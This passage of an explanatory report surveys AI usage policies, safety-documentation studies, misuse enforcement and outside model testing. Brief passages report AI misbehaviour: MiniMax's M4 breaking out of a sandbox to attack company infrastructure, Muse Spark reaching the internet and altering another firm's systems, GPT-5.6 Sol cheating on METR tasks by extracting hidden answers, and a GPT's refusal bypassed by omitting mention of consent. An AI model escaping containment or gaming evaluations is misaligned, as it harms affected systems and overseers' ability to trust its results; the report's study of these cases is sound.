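A policy that did bind everyone would raise a different problem, because private companies would be setting rules for the public. Klyman examined 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and found 127 different restrictions, which the developers had written without input from users or outside partners. Klyman thinks the developers were protecting themselves from legal, political and reputational risk more than they were protecting users.

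Open-weight developers prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers of hosted models. Klyman offers several possible reasons, including the long standard lists of prohibited uses in RAILs. Another is that a developer that cannot enforce its policy loses little by adding more prohibitions.

Long lists of banned uses can prohibit useful work. Meta's Llama 2 policy banned uses related to operating heavy machinery if they risked death or injury, but it did not define heavy machinery. Klyman thinks a robotics company could plausibly have broken this rule by using Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Several developers restrict content about illegal drugs, which could affect both dealers and charities that give drug users safety advice.

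The revised Apache licence would make this problem worse in one respect. If many developers adopted it with Meta's policy attached, one company's choices would become the rules for all their models. Klyman wants developers to agree on more common ground, since cloud companies struggle to apply a different policy to each model they host. But a common policy should reflect more than one company's view of acceptable use.

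Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A law applies even to someone who finds an unlabelled copy of a model and has never agreed to any terms. They acknowledge that the US constitution's protection of free speech limits what lawmakers can ban, so a company might be able to prohibit some hate speech and disinformation that Congress could not. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the company, and private rules also depend on the company's willingness to enforce them. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to act against competitors long before they act against harmful users.

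Policies can still affect behaviour even when a court might not uphold them. Klyman expects business users to comply to avoid legal risk, and notes that most people don't want to produce prohibited content anyway. A bank's lawyers would probably stop it from using Llama for something Meta forbids, even if they thought Meta would lose in court. The policy is less likely to deter a fraudster running the same model at home, who has little reason to read it and no lawyers checking compliance.

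## How many developers publish safety documentation, and how complete is it?

Nearly every popular open-weight model comes with a model card, but researchers found safety test results for far fewer. The headline figures in five surveys from 2025 and 2026 range from 3.6% to 99.6%, mainly because the surveys count different things.

### Popular open-weight models

Chae and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and checked what each one came with.

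| What the model had | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The top row means little, because a README file with a few lines of installation instructions would count as a card.

The safety figure probably also overstates how much safety information developers publish. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words in 12 categories, based on a list of AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. Some of the words are specific, such as "malware" and "phishing", but others could appear in any description of a language model. The category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks includes every word that begins with "capabilit". A sentence saying that a model has strong reasoning capabilities and works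 well in agentic environments would count under CBRN risks, information security and environmental impacts, even though it mentions no dangers.

Information security was the most common category, with 288 models, followed by CBRN with 256. The CBRN count is hard to believe, since it would mean that half of the most popular open models come with a discussion of weapons. The search could also miss safety results that a developer puts in a separate report and only links to. But false matches on generic words probably affect the count more, so the share of cards with useful safety information is probably well below three quarters.

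A keyword count can't measure quality. Chae and colleagues write that safety sections often consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer tested or when the model failed. A firm building a homework app can't tell from that warning whether the model mishandles one conversation about self-harm in ten or one in ten thousand. Model cards also rarely disclose in any standard way whether the developer trained the model on another model's outputs. Without that information, the firm can't tell where the model learned to refuse requests or which flaws it may have picked up.

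Chae and colleagues did not find that more popular models had better documentation. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how many keywords a card contained. All 500 models in the study were already popular, however, so this result doesn't show whether obscure models have worse documentation.

The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. A few companies can therefore shift the totals. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's separate usage policy. If Alibaba linked to that policy from each Qwen card, the share of models with a policy would rise from 21.2% to about 40%.

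### Thirteen companies and 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies instead of individual model cards. The researchers contacted 23 developers and scored 13 on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could disclose about its main model or its own practices. The average score was 40.69, or about 36 without IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the index's three years. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

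A company with a low total may still document safety well. Nine of the indicators concern computing power and its effects, including the water used in training, and only ten concern the model's risks and the safeguards against them. Documentation for responsible use, protections for outside developers who use the model, and protections for business customers are three other indicators especially relevant to builders. A company could miss all three and still score 97, so a builder should look at the separate indicators before the total.

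Most companies disclose some risk tests, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often reveal too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to measure the model's abilities. A model that has already seen the questions can score well on them but do badly on a builder's own tasks.

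The average in 2024 was 58, but the 17-point drop overstates the change. Wan and colleagues replaced or tightened many of the indicators and added four low-scoring companies: xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26). The nine companies that appeared in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, so the newcomers lowered the overall average by about eight points.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the centre contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% the year before. For six of the 13 companies, the researchers had to collect the information themselves, with help from an AI agent, and may have missed documents that those companies would have pointed out.

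Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower. Mistral fell by 37 points, perhaps partly because it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta submitted one both times and still fell by 29. IBM and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, improved their scores under the new indicators, so it was possible to score higher despite the stricter standards.

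The five developers whose main models were open-weight averaged about 50, compared with about 35 for the other eight. The gap is largely due to IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, averaged 30. Documentation matters to builders because they cannot tell from the weights alone what the developer trained a model on or which dangers it tested for.

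### Agents built on the models

Safety documentation is sparser for agents built on AI models than for the models themselves. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents based on information available up to the end of 2025. Only four had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

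All four system cards come from companies that train their own models. None of the agents that other companies built on a purchased or downloaded model had its own card, even though model developers repeatedly tell such companies, in responsible use guides and model cards, to test their finished products. Those companies may have done the tests, but their customers have no system card that shows it.

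The underlying model's card is a poor substitute for documentation of the agent itself. OpenAI can measure how well a model resists instructions hidden in a web page, but the maker of a browser agent decides whether the agent can use saved passwords and when it must ask before buying something. Leon Staufer, who led the survey, says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the language model and disclose little about the agent built on it.

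Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no results from outside testers for 23. They had documented vulnerabilities to prompt injection for only two. Of the 13 agents the researchers considered most autonomous, only four came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself.

The researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields they tried to fill in about the 30 agents, or about 15%. The safety fields were blank much more often, at 64% for agents that browse the web, 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents. Browser agents, which had the highest share of blank safety fields, also operate with the least supervision, so they can do the most before anyone notices a mistake.

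The survey covered well-known products, and one of its selection criteria was a developer valuation of more than $1 billion. Small firms have fewer people to write safety documents and probably publish even less.

### Releases by Chinese companies

The lowest figure, 3.6%, comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters report on the findings. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and could match a published safety result to 31 specific models. Only nine of those 31 had a result available by launch, so a firm that adopted one of the other 22 on release day had to choose without one.

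SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

The 3.6% figure gives a minor release from 2021 the same weight as a flagship model from 2026, although safety reporting was rare everywhere in 2021. A company that tests one model and publishes a report on the whole family may also get credit for only one release. Without a count of American or European releases by the same method, the figure can't show how far Chinese companies lag behind.

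Other surveys suggest that Chinese developers do publish less safety documentation than others. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored low in the Transparency Index, and the Cambridge-led team found a published safety framework or compliance standard for only one of the five Chinese agents it examined.

Chinese practice may be changing. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk at the start of December, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax, another of the nine companies, disclosed that its new M4 model could break out of a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure, and it restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version. DeepSeek's policy would not have raised the SemiAnalysis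 figure because it is a set of rules, not a test result, but MiniMax's disclosure is much closer to what SemiAnalysis was looking for.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to nine companies, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Members of a panel of seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The table shows two of the six areas.

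| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| xAI | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | D- | F |

Despite its name, the information-sharing grade has little to do with model cards. Two of its ten indicators concern the instructions and rules that a company gives its models. Others cover incident reports, international pledges and the company's position on AI laws. One indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Refusing to sign would count against a company even if it published excellent test results.

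The risk-assessment grade is closer to what a builder needs from a card. The experts considered which dangerous abilities a company tests for, how openly it describes the tests and whether outsiders take part. No company got higher than C+. Mistral got an F, which is consistent with the lack of safety results in its card for Medium 3.5, although the grade covers the whole company.

The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, so two of them might grade the same evidence differently. Averaging their grades reduces the effect of one unusually strict or generous expert, but readers can't recalculate a grade from the evidence the way they can recount cards on Hugging Face.

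### Why the figures differ

Suppose a Chinese company privately tests a popular open-weight model, then releases it with a model card that warns only that it may produce harmful content. Chae and colleagues would count the model towards the 75.2% if their search term "harm" also matches longer words such as "harmful". SemiAnalysis would not include it in the 3.6%, because the company has published no results. Wan and colleagues would presumably give the company no credit for the undisclosed evaluation. If another firm then built a browser agent on the model, the AI Agent Index would look for a separate card for the agent.

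Company rankings differ for similar reasons. Anthropic has the best information-sharing grade from the Future of Life Institute but is in the middle group of the Transparency Index, where the average score is 36. The index gives many points for details of training data and computing power, which hardly affect the institute's grade. Meta does well in the keyword search and worse in both company rankings. This may be partly because the search included every popular Meta model, including older ones that people still download, while the index focused on each company's current flagship model.

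Some results are consistent across methods. Mistral and xAI score low in both company rankings, and so do the Chinese developers that each ranking covers. Across the surveys, developers are also more likely to describe what a model can do than how they tested its safety. The AI Agent Index shows this most clearly because it checks the same products for both kinds of information.

### Why the gaps persist

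If downloads don't depend on documentation, a company that spends weeks describing its model's failures in a thorough card gains no users and may give critics something to quote. Five large American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle of a ranking by Wan and colleagues, who suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have no strong reason to aim for a high one.

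The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. A bank can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers about training data and testing, which someone downloading a free model can't do. This could explain why these three disclose more, although IBM may just care more about transparency than its rivals. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but finished in the middle group.

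Documentation templates also let developers skip the hard parts. Chae and colleagues point out that sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional even where a standard template includes them. They cite earlier research with similar findings, including a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues. Developers tended to describe the model, its training data and its intended uses, and to neglect its limitations and how they had evaluated it. Finding out how a model fails takes more work than stating its size and purpose, which its developer already knows.

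Disclosure can also be legally risky. Training data is one of the subjects companies reveal least about, and Anthropic settled a copyright case over its training data for $1.5 billion. A company's lawyers may well advise against publishing a list of sources that other rights holders could search. Legal risk better explains why companies are silent about data than why they are silent about safety tests, though a record of known failures could also help someone suing over a harmful answer.

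Sometimes a developer doesn't have the information needed to complete its model card. A small company may train its model on answers from a closed model such as Gemini, whose training data it has never seen. It can name Gemini in its card, but it can't say which biases or habits its own model picked up. If others then fine-tune that model and copy its card, they pass on test results from before the fine-tuning.

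Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for open-weight models to address several of these problems. The developer first states which models it started from, whose outputs it trained on, and whether people or another AI judged the answers during training. The card then records how the model responds when a user makes a harmful request directly, hides it in a role-play, or builds up to it over several messages. Chae and colleagues say that anyone who fine-tunes the model should repeat the safety tests and update the card.

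Critics of mandatory disclosure have long argued that forms like this burden the people who complete them without informing anyone, much as people accept privacy notices without reading them. Extra items can also crowd out the useful ones. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers. Many builders are technically skilled, but open models also attract hobbyists and very small firms, and the proposed card has dozens of boxes to tick. A developer could tick most of them and still write nothing useful in the spaces for test results. The questions about role-play and gradual escalation seem the most valuable, because a builder could compare the answers across models and repeat the tests. Developers might be more likely to adopt a much shorter card with only those questions and the model's ancestry.

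### Missing documents and missing tests

All these surveys depend largely on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish companies with poor safety practices from those that don't disclose their practices. SemiAnalysis notes that the companies behind the 813 silent releases may have tested them privately.

There is good evidence that companies know more than they publish. When researchers for the 2024 Transparency Index asked developers to report on 100 indicators, the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of them. Much of this information concerned training and usage policies rather than safety tests.

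A model's documents may also omit tests by outsiders. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, describes tests by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. In July 2025 CAICT published risk ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), rating two high-risk and nine medium-risk. But CAICT anonymises most of its results, so they are of little use to a builder choosing among those models.

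Outside evaluators can sometimes fill gaps in a developer's documentation. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it noted that the developer had reported no results on tests of hacking ability. CAISI ran its own tests and found the model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. A builder who read only Z.ai's results could not have told how good the model was at hacking.

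For a builder choosing a model, an unpublished test is better than no test, since the developer may have fixed the weaknesses it found. But the builder can't learn from it which weaknesses remain, and has to plan as if the model had never been tested. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose would partly solve this problem. For some attacks, such as tricking the model into revealing its instructions, the developer must choose between "resistant", "vulnerable" and "not tested". If the developer chooses "not tested", the builder knows to run that test first.

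## Do downstream developers follow the rules, and do model developers enforce them?

Downstream developers follow only some of the advice in responsible use guides, and many chatbots in OpenAI's store have broken its usage policy. Developers of hosted models ban people who misuse them, but most publish too little for outsiders to judge how much misuse they miss. Developers of open-weight models can do little about forbidden uses on other people's computers.

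### What builders say they do

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build software on models trained by others. They interviewed 16 developers for about an hour each, then surveyed 86 more through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, by type of failure.

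In the survey, 79% agreed that vague or absent guidelines make it harder to prevent failures. The question covered policies of every kind, not just guides such as Meta's. One interviewee's example was a rule against "untrusted" third-party software libraries, which left the team to decide which libraries to trust. Unclear or missing guidelines ranked ninth of 11 challenges by average score. Staff shortages and poor documentation of models and datasets tied for first, so clearer rules would probably not help much at a firm with nobody to carry them out.

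Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested for failures. Some combined automated scoring with human review, while others asked the model a few random questions and read the answers. Only five described looking up a model's known risks before choosing it, and only three described identifying the product's users and what information would be sensitive for them. Meta's guide puts this kind of work at the very start. Interviewees may have taken steps they did not mention.

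Half of the interviewees relied on other companies having already dealt with some of the risks. One said that many people choose Meta, and "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". In its guide, Meta leaves that work to builders, so it may not get done.

Seven interviewees filtered the model's inputs or outputs. One used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and another used simple text-matching rules to remove private information. Neither the interviews nor the survey can show how often builders install the classifiers that guides recommend. The survey didn't ask about filtering because Gao and colleagues limited its questions on safety work to practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned.

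Builders seem to worry less about misuse than about a model misbehaving by itself. In the survey, 27% gave low priority to testing for misuse, compared with 16% for testing the model's own behaviour. Yet irresponsible or unintended use featured in 30.9% of the incidents in the database, and malicious use in 27.7%. Gao and colleagues conclude that builders give misuse too little attention. The comparison gives this conclusion some support, but the database also covers products such as self-driving cars, which few respondents would have built.

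Collecting users' reports of failures was the least common practice in the survey, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. Some considered it outside a software engineer's job. A downstream developer who never hears about harmful output can't report it to the model developer.

All these answers describe the respondents' own work, and people may well exaggerate how careful they are. Nearly half of the survey group had only one or two years of experience with deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. Tests of finished products avoid the problem of exaggeration.

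### Chatbots in OpenAI's store

In January 2024, OpenAI opened its GPT Store, which offers custom GPTs, chatbots that people make by giving an OpenAI model written instructions, files or connections to outside services. OpenAI reviews each one before publication, partly by automated means, and its policy prohibited GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". Hundreds of AI girlfriends still appeared within two days, according to *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, an early 2024 report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) describes several found by searching for "girlfriend" and warns that makers can get around a list of banned words by using synonyms.

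*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested the store on a larger scale. The researchers searched it for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" and sent five direct requests to each of 782 GPTs. They wrote out OpenAI's brief rules in more detail and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge the answers against them. In a check on 40 answers, its judgments matched a person's 97.5% of the time. It found that 58.7% of the GPTs broke a rule at least once.

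| Type of GPT | Share that broke a rule | Typical violation |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic | 98.0% | Acting as the user's partner |
| Academic | About two-thirds | Writing a complete essay or assignment |
| Cybersecurity | 7.4% | Explaining how to monitor people when the request did not mention consent |

The researchers looked for GPTs in areas where they expected trouble, and one bad answer in five was enough for a GPT to fail, so these figures don't describe the whole store. The academic figure also depends on a strict reading of the policy. OpenAI banned academic dishonesty, but a teacher might want a complete essay as a model answer. The romantic figure is more convincing because many of those GPTs openly offered what OpenAI had banned.

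A user could easily get around one cybersecurity GPT's refusal. It refused to help build a monitoring tool when the researchers said the target had not consented, but it gave the instructions when they left out any mention of consent.

The violations often came mainly from GPT-4 itself rather than from the builders. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues gave ordinary GPT-4 the same requests they had used to test 688 of the GPTs. Of these GPTs, 382 had broken a rule, and GPT-4 also broke one in 348 of those cases (91%). One popular GPT wrote a university essay on request even though its maker advertised it only for searching and summarising documents. A builder could therefore break OpenAI's rules by doing little more than publishing OpenAI's own model under a new name. Some makers of romantic GPTs, however, contributed to the problem themselves by adding links to outside services that offered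 similar chatbots.

Some violations don't show up in conversation, so someone chatting with a GPT would have little reason to suspect them. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 "Actions", the connections that let a GPT use an outside service. Several Actions collected passwords or other sensitive data, which OpenAI prohibits, and only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected.

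OpenAI responded slowly to the 2025 audit. Five days after the researchers emailed their evidence, OpenAI thanked them and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which was impractical because there were so many. Over the next two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs disappeared from the store, including ones for simulating romantic partners, cheating on coursework and giving sexual guidance to teenagers.

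Cost does not explain the delay. The researchers spent $10.06 on AI models for the entire audit, just over a cent per GPT, and estimate that five minutes of human review would cost about $1.25. OpenAI may have disagreed with their reading of its rules or had more urgent work. But it could have started looking for AI girlfriends by entering "girlfriend" in its own search box.

### How OpenAI finds and bans users

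To enforce rules on a hosted model, a developer first has to detect violations. OpenAI's January 2024 policy for custom GPTs listed automated systems, human review and user reports as ways to do this. Other companies also supply leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, which could presumably see more easily how the group approached its victims.

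Someone then has to review the activity for patterns, since a single message may look harmless. Flirtatious texts are legal, and many honest businesses ask ChatGPT to polish their advertising. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, partly by typing requests into ChatGPT and partly through an automated chatbot.

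OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a political operation in which a group of accounts invented US-based and Chinese immigrant characters to promote an influencer's criticism of the United States. The same accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social media sites and had it edit their work reports. Requests like these probably reveal more about an operation's purpose than its posts do.

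Investigators can find a pattern of abuse only if the records still exist. In early 2024, the Center for American Progress found that some developers kept conversations for 30 days to monitor for abuse, while others kept them for as long as they considered reasonably necessary. The shorter period protects ordinary users' privacy, but it may leave investigators with little evidence if a tip arrives two months later.

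The next step is a warning or a penalty. OpenAI's policy for custom GPTs listed warnings, limits on sharing, and exclusion from the store or from earning money there. A warning is sensible for a teacher whose homework bot writes whole essays, but it would only prompt a scam network to hide better. OpenAI bans accounts that break its rules and sometimes shares what it has learned with partners. Suspending a business customer is harder to get right, because everyone who uses that customer's product loses the service too.

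The last step is an appeal, which matters because both automated systems and reviewers make mistakes. The Center for American Progress pointed to users on OpenAI's help pages who couldn't work out why they had lost access. It wanted every developer to offer appeals and have a person review them promptly.

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The figure shows that OpenAI enforces its policy against organised groups, but a network can have any number of accounts, and nobody outside the company can tell how many networks it missed.

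A ban also doesn't necessarily stop an operation for good. The longer report accompanying that announcement, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after OpenAI had acted against it. The operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work. A ban still slows them down, but they can move to another company's model or download one. Each company then sees only part of an operation, which makes tips like WhatsApp's more valuable.

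### What companies disclose about enforcement

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index assessed whether each of 13 companies disclosed how it enforces its acceptable use policy and whether it published enforcement statistics. Wan and colleagues scored these two questions together with three others: who may use the model, which uses the policy allows, and whether the rules differ by region. Every company got credit for disclosing its permitted users and uses, so each company's total shows how many of the other three points it earned. This limits how many of the two enforcement points it could have earned.

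| Company | Points out of the remaining three | Enforcement questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | Both |
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer | 2 | At least one |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 1 | At most one |
| Meta | 0 | Neither |

The threat reports OpenAI regularly publishes are mostly case studies, which may explain its place in the table. They help other companies recognise a scam, but a reader can't use them to work out how many customers OpenAI warned or banned, or for what. The scores date from 2025, so some companies may have disclosed more since.

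Ban totals would not show how strictly a company enforces its rules either. Suppose one company bans 100,000 accounts in a year and another bans 10,000. The first may be stricter, attract more criminals, or have ten times as many users. Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model, so outsiders could not calculate a ban rate.

The 2025 index also dropped earlier questions about whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals, so even Anthropic's full marks don't show that a wrongly banned customer can get an account back. The number of successful appeals would be especially useful, because careless bans also raise a company's ban total.

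### Products built through an API

Developers can enforce rules on firms that use their hosted models through an API, but the Center for American Progress argued in 2024 that they were making little use of this power. It noted that the developers' own chatbots had filters that users couldn't switch off, and some had a button for reporting bad answers. Firms that built products on the same models through the API had to accept a usage policy, but developers mostly just recommended safety tools to them. The think tank called the safety requirements for these firms "almost nonexistent".

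It raised particular concerns about reporting. Major developers required firms to tell users when they were talking to an AI. Users could complain to a firm that broke this rule, but the firm had no incentive to report itself to the developer. Users might not know which developer to contact, since nothing required the firm to name the model it used.

Microsoft was a partial exception, because its service for OpenAI models included a compulsory content filter. The Center for American Progress wanted all developers to switch moderation on by default and require firms to justify turning it off. It also wanted every product to let users report problems directly to the model developer.

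The best argument against uniform requirements is that downstream developers need different safety settings. A firm that helps moderators sort abusive messages has to put those messages into the model, and a standard filter might make its business unworkable. An exemption would solve this, but a small firm might wait weeks for one. Closer supervision also gives the model developer more access to its customers' private data and more power over firms that may compete with it. The Center for American Progress acknowledged that Apple's practice of approving apps in advance has raised similar concerns about competition.

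Some rules and safeguards have since become stricter. In early 2024, Anthropic's acceptable use policy was barely a page long, but it now sets extra requirements for uses that Anthropic considers high-risk. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's tool use should also cover products that other firms have built.

The gap has narrowed more for dangerous uses than for everyday protection. For example, a firm that builds a homework app on Astra would probably still have to create its own parental controls. Stricter terms would require such firms to do this, but OpenAI would still have to check that they did. Its record of checking the GPT Store is not encouraging, even though it could search every listing there.

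### When the weights are public

A developer that releases a model's weights can't enforce its rules by suspending a user's account. It can ask a repository to take down a modified version, accuse a user of breaking the licence, or publicly condemn the use. After a takedown, people can still share altered copies that lack the safeguards. To bring a licence claim, the developer first has to identify the user, and the claim may then fail in court.

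The best-known test of Meta's policy came in November 2024. Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the Chinese military's main research academy, had used an early Llama model to build a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's policy prohibited military uses. Meta said any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and violated its policy, and it played down the importance of a single outdated model.

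Meta could do little more than object, because it had no way to take the model back from people who used it without permission. The case became public because the researchers had described their work in a paper, and a military team that published nothing could have done the same work unnoticed. Within days, Meta changed its rules for users who wanted its permission, announcing that it would make Llama available to US government agencies and contractors working on national security.

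In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on code for a social media surveillance tool. The tool itself appeared to run on a version of Meta's Llama, and the case came to light because the users also needed a hosted model. OpenAI could close the ChatGPT accounts, but neither it nor Meta could switch off the tool.

The Center for American Progress complained in 2024 that Meta gave no details of how it would enforce its Llama 2 policy. Meta's zero in the table suggests that it still had not done so a year later. Meta may have little enforcement to disclose, but it invites people to report violations and could publish how many reports it receives and how it responds. IBM and AI21 Labs, whose main models in the index were also open-weight, each answered at least one of the two enforcement questions.

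A cloud company that hosts Llama for a downstream developer may supervise that developer more than Meta does. If the host cuts off access, though, the developer can download the same weights and keep using the model.

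## Who checks what model developers say in their documents?

Journalists and researchers can easily see whether a company has published a safety report it promised. To check whether the report is accurate, they usually need access that only the company can give. To notice that a company has changed a promise, they need an old copy of the document to compare with the new one.

### Late and missing reports

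In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and five other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish a report on each significant new model, including its limitations and safety tests. This commitment applied only to models beyond the "current industry frontier", of which GPT-4 was given as an example. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and OpenAI also promised to be open about how they manage the risks of their most advanced models.

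Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google said the release was experimental and a card would follow. About three weeks later it published a short card, which critics said contained little about dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

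OpenAI and Google each decided when their own promises to publish safety documents applied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. If "frontier" means the best models of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was well past it. If the frontier moves as models improve, OpenAI was probably right, since it already had stronger models. A month after the release, it opened a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1. Google's excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro seems weaker, because the public could already use the model.

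Late disclosure continued in 2026. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. An outside testing company had misconfigured the test. Meta offered the model through its API from 9 July but did not disclose the incident until 5 August. Even if Meta learned of the incident late, firms that adopted the model in July did not know about it when they chose the model.

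*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses public evidence to score 16 companies on all eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. As in other surveys of public evidence, some of those companies may have scored zero because they disclosed too little, rather than because their security was poor.

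### What outside testers could see in 2025

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies worked with outside testers. It found no mention of such testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The table shows the other five. Several details come from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer | Testers | Deepest access | Longest access before release | Who controlled publication |
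|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | An early version of the model | Not stated | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Nine named organisations | A version without refusal training or filters | Two to three weeks | OpenAI had to approve publication of pre-release work |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed | The model with its filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's staff wrote the reports |
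| xAI | Unnamed | A version without refusal training or filters | More than five weeks | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | CAICT, a Chinese government institute | A version without refusal training or filters | Not stated | Testers, without approval once the model was out |

A version of the model without refusal training lets testers measure what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. This matters most for open-weight models.

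Google let its testers choose their own methods, but Google's experts then rated how serious the findings were, so its report could describe a result as minor even if the tester thought it was alarming. OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system cards, although testers could run their own tests on a released model and publish the results freely.

Z.ai's terms look the most generous, but CAICT still anonymises most of its results.

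METR (2026) was unusually frank about the terms under which it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR understood that this review would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at the teams' request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

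The test also failed to establish how long a software task Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden answers, that METR's estimate ranged from about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It concluded from other evidence, including scores OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

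### METR at Anthropic

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and an outsider with only API access can't see those.

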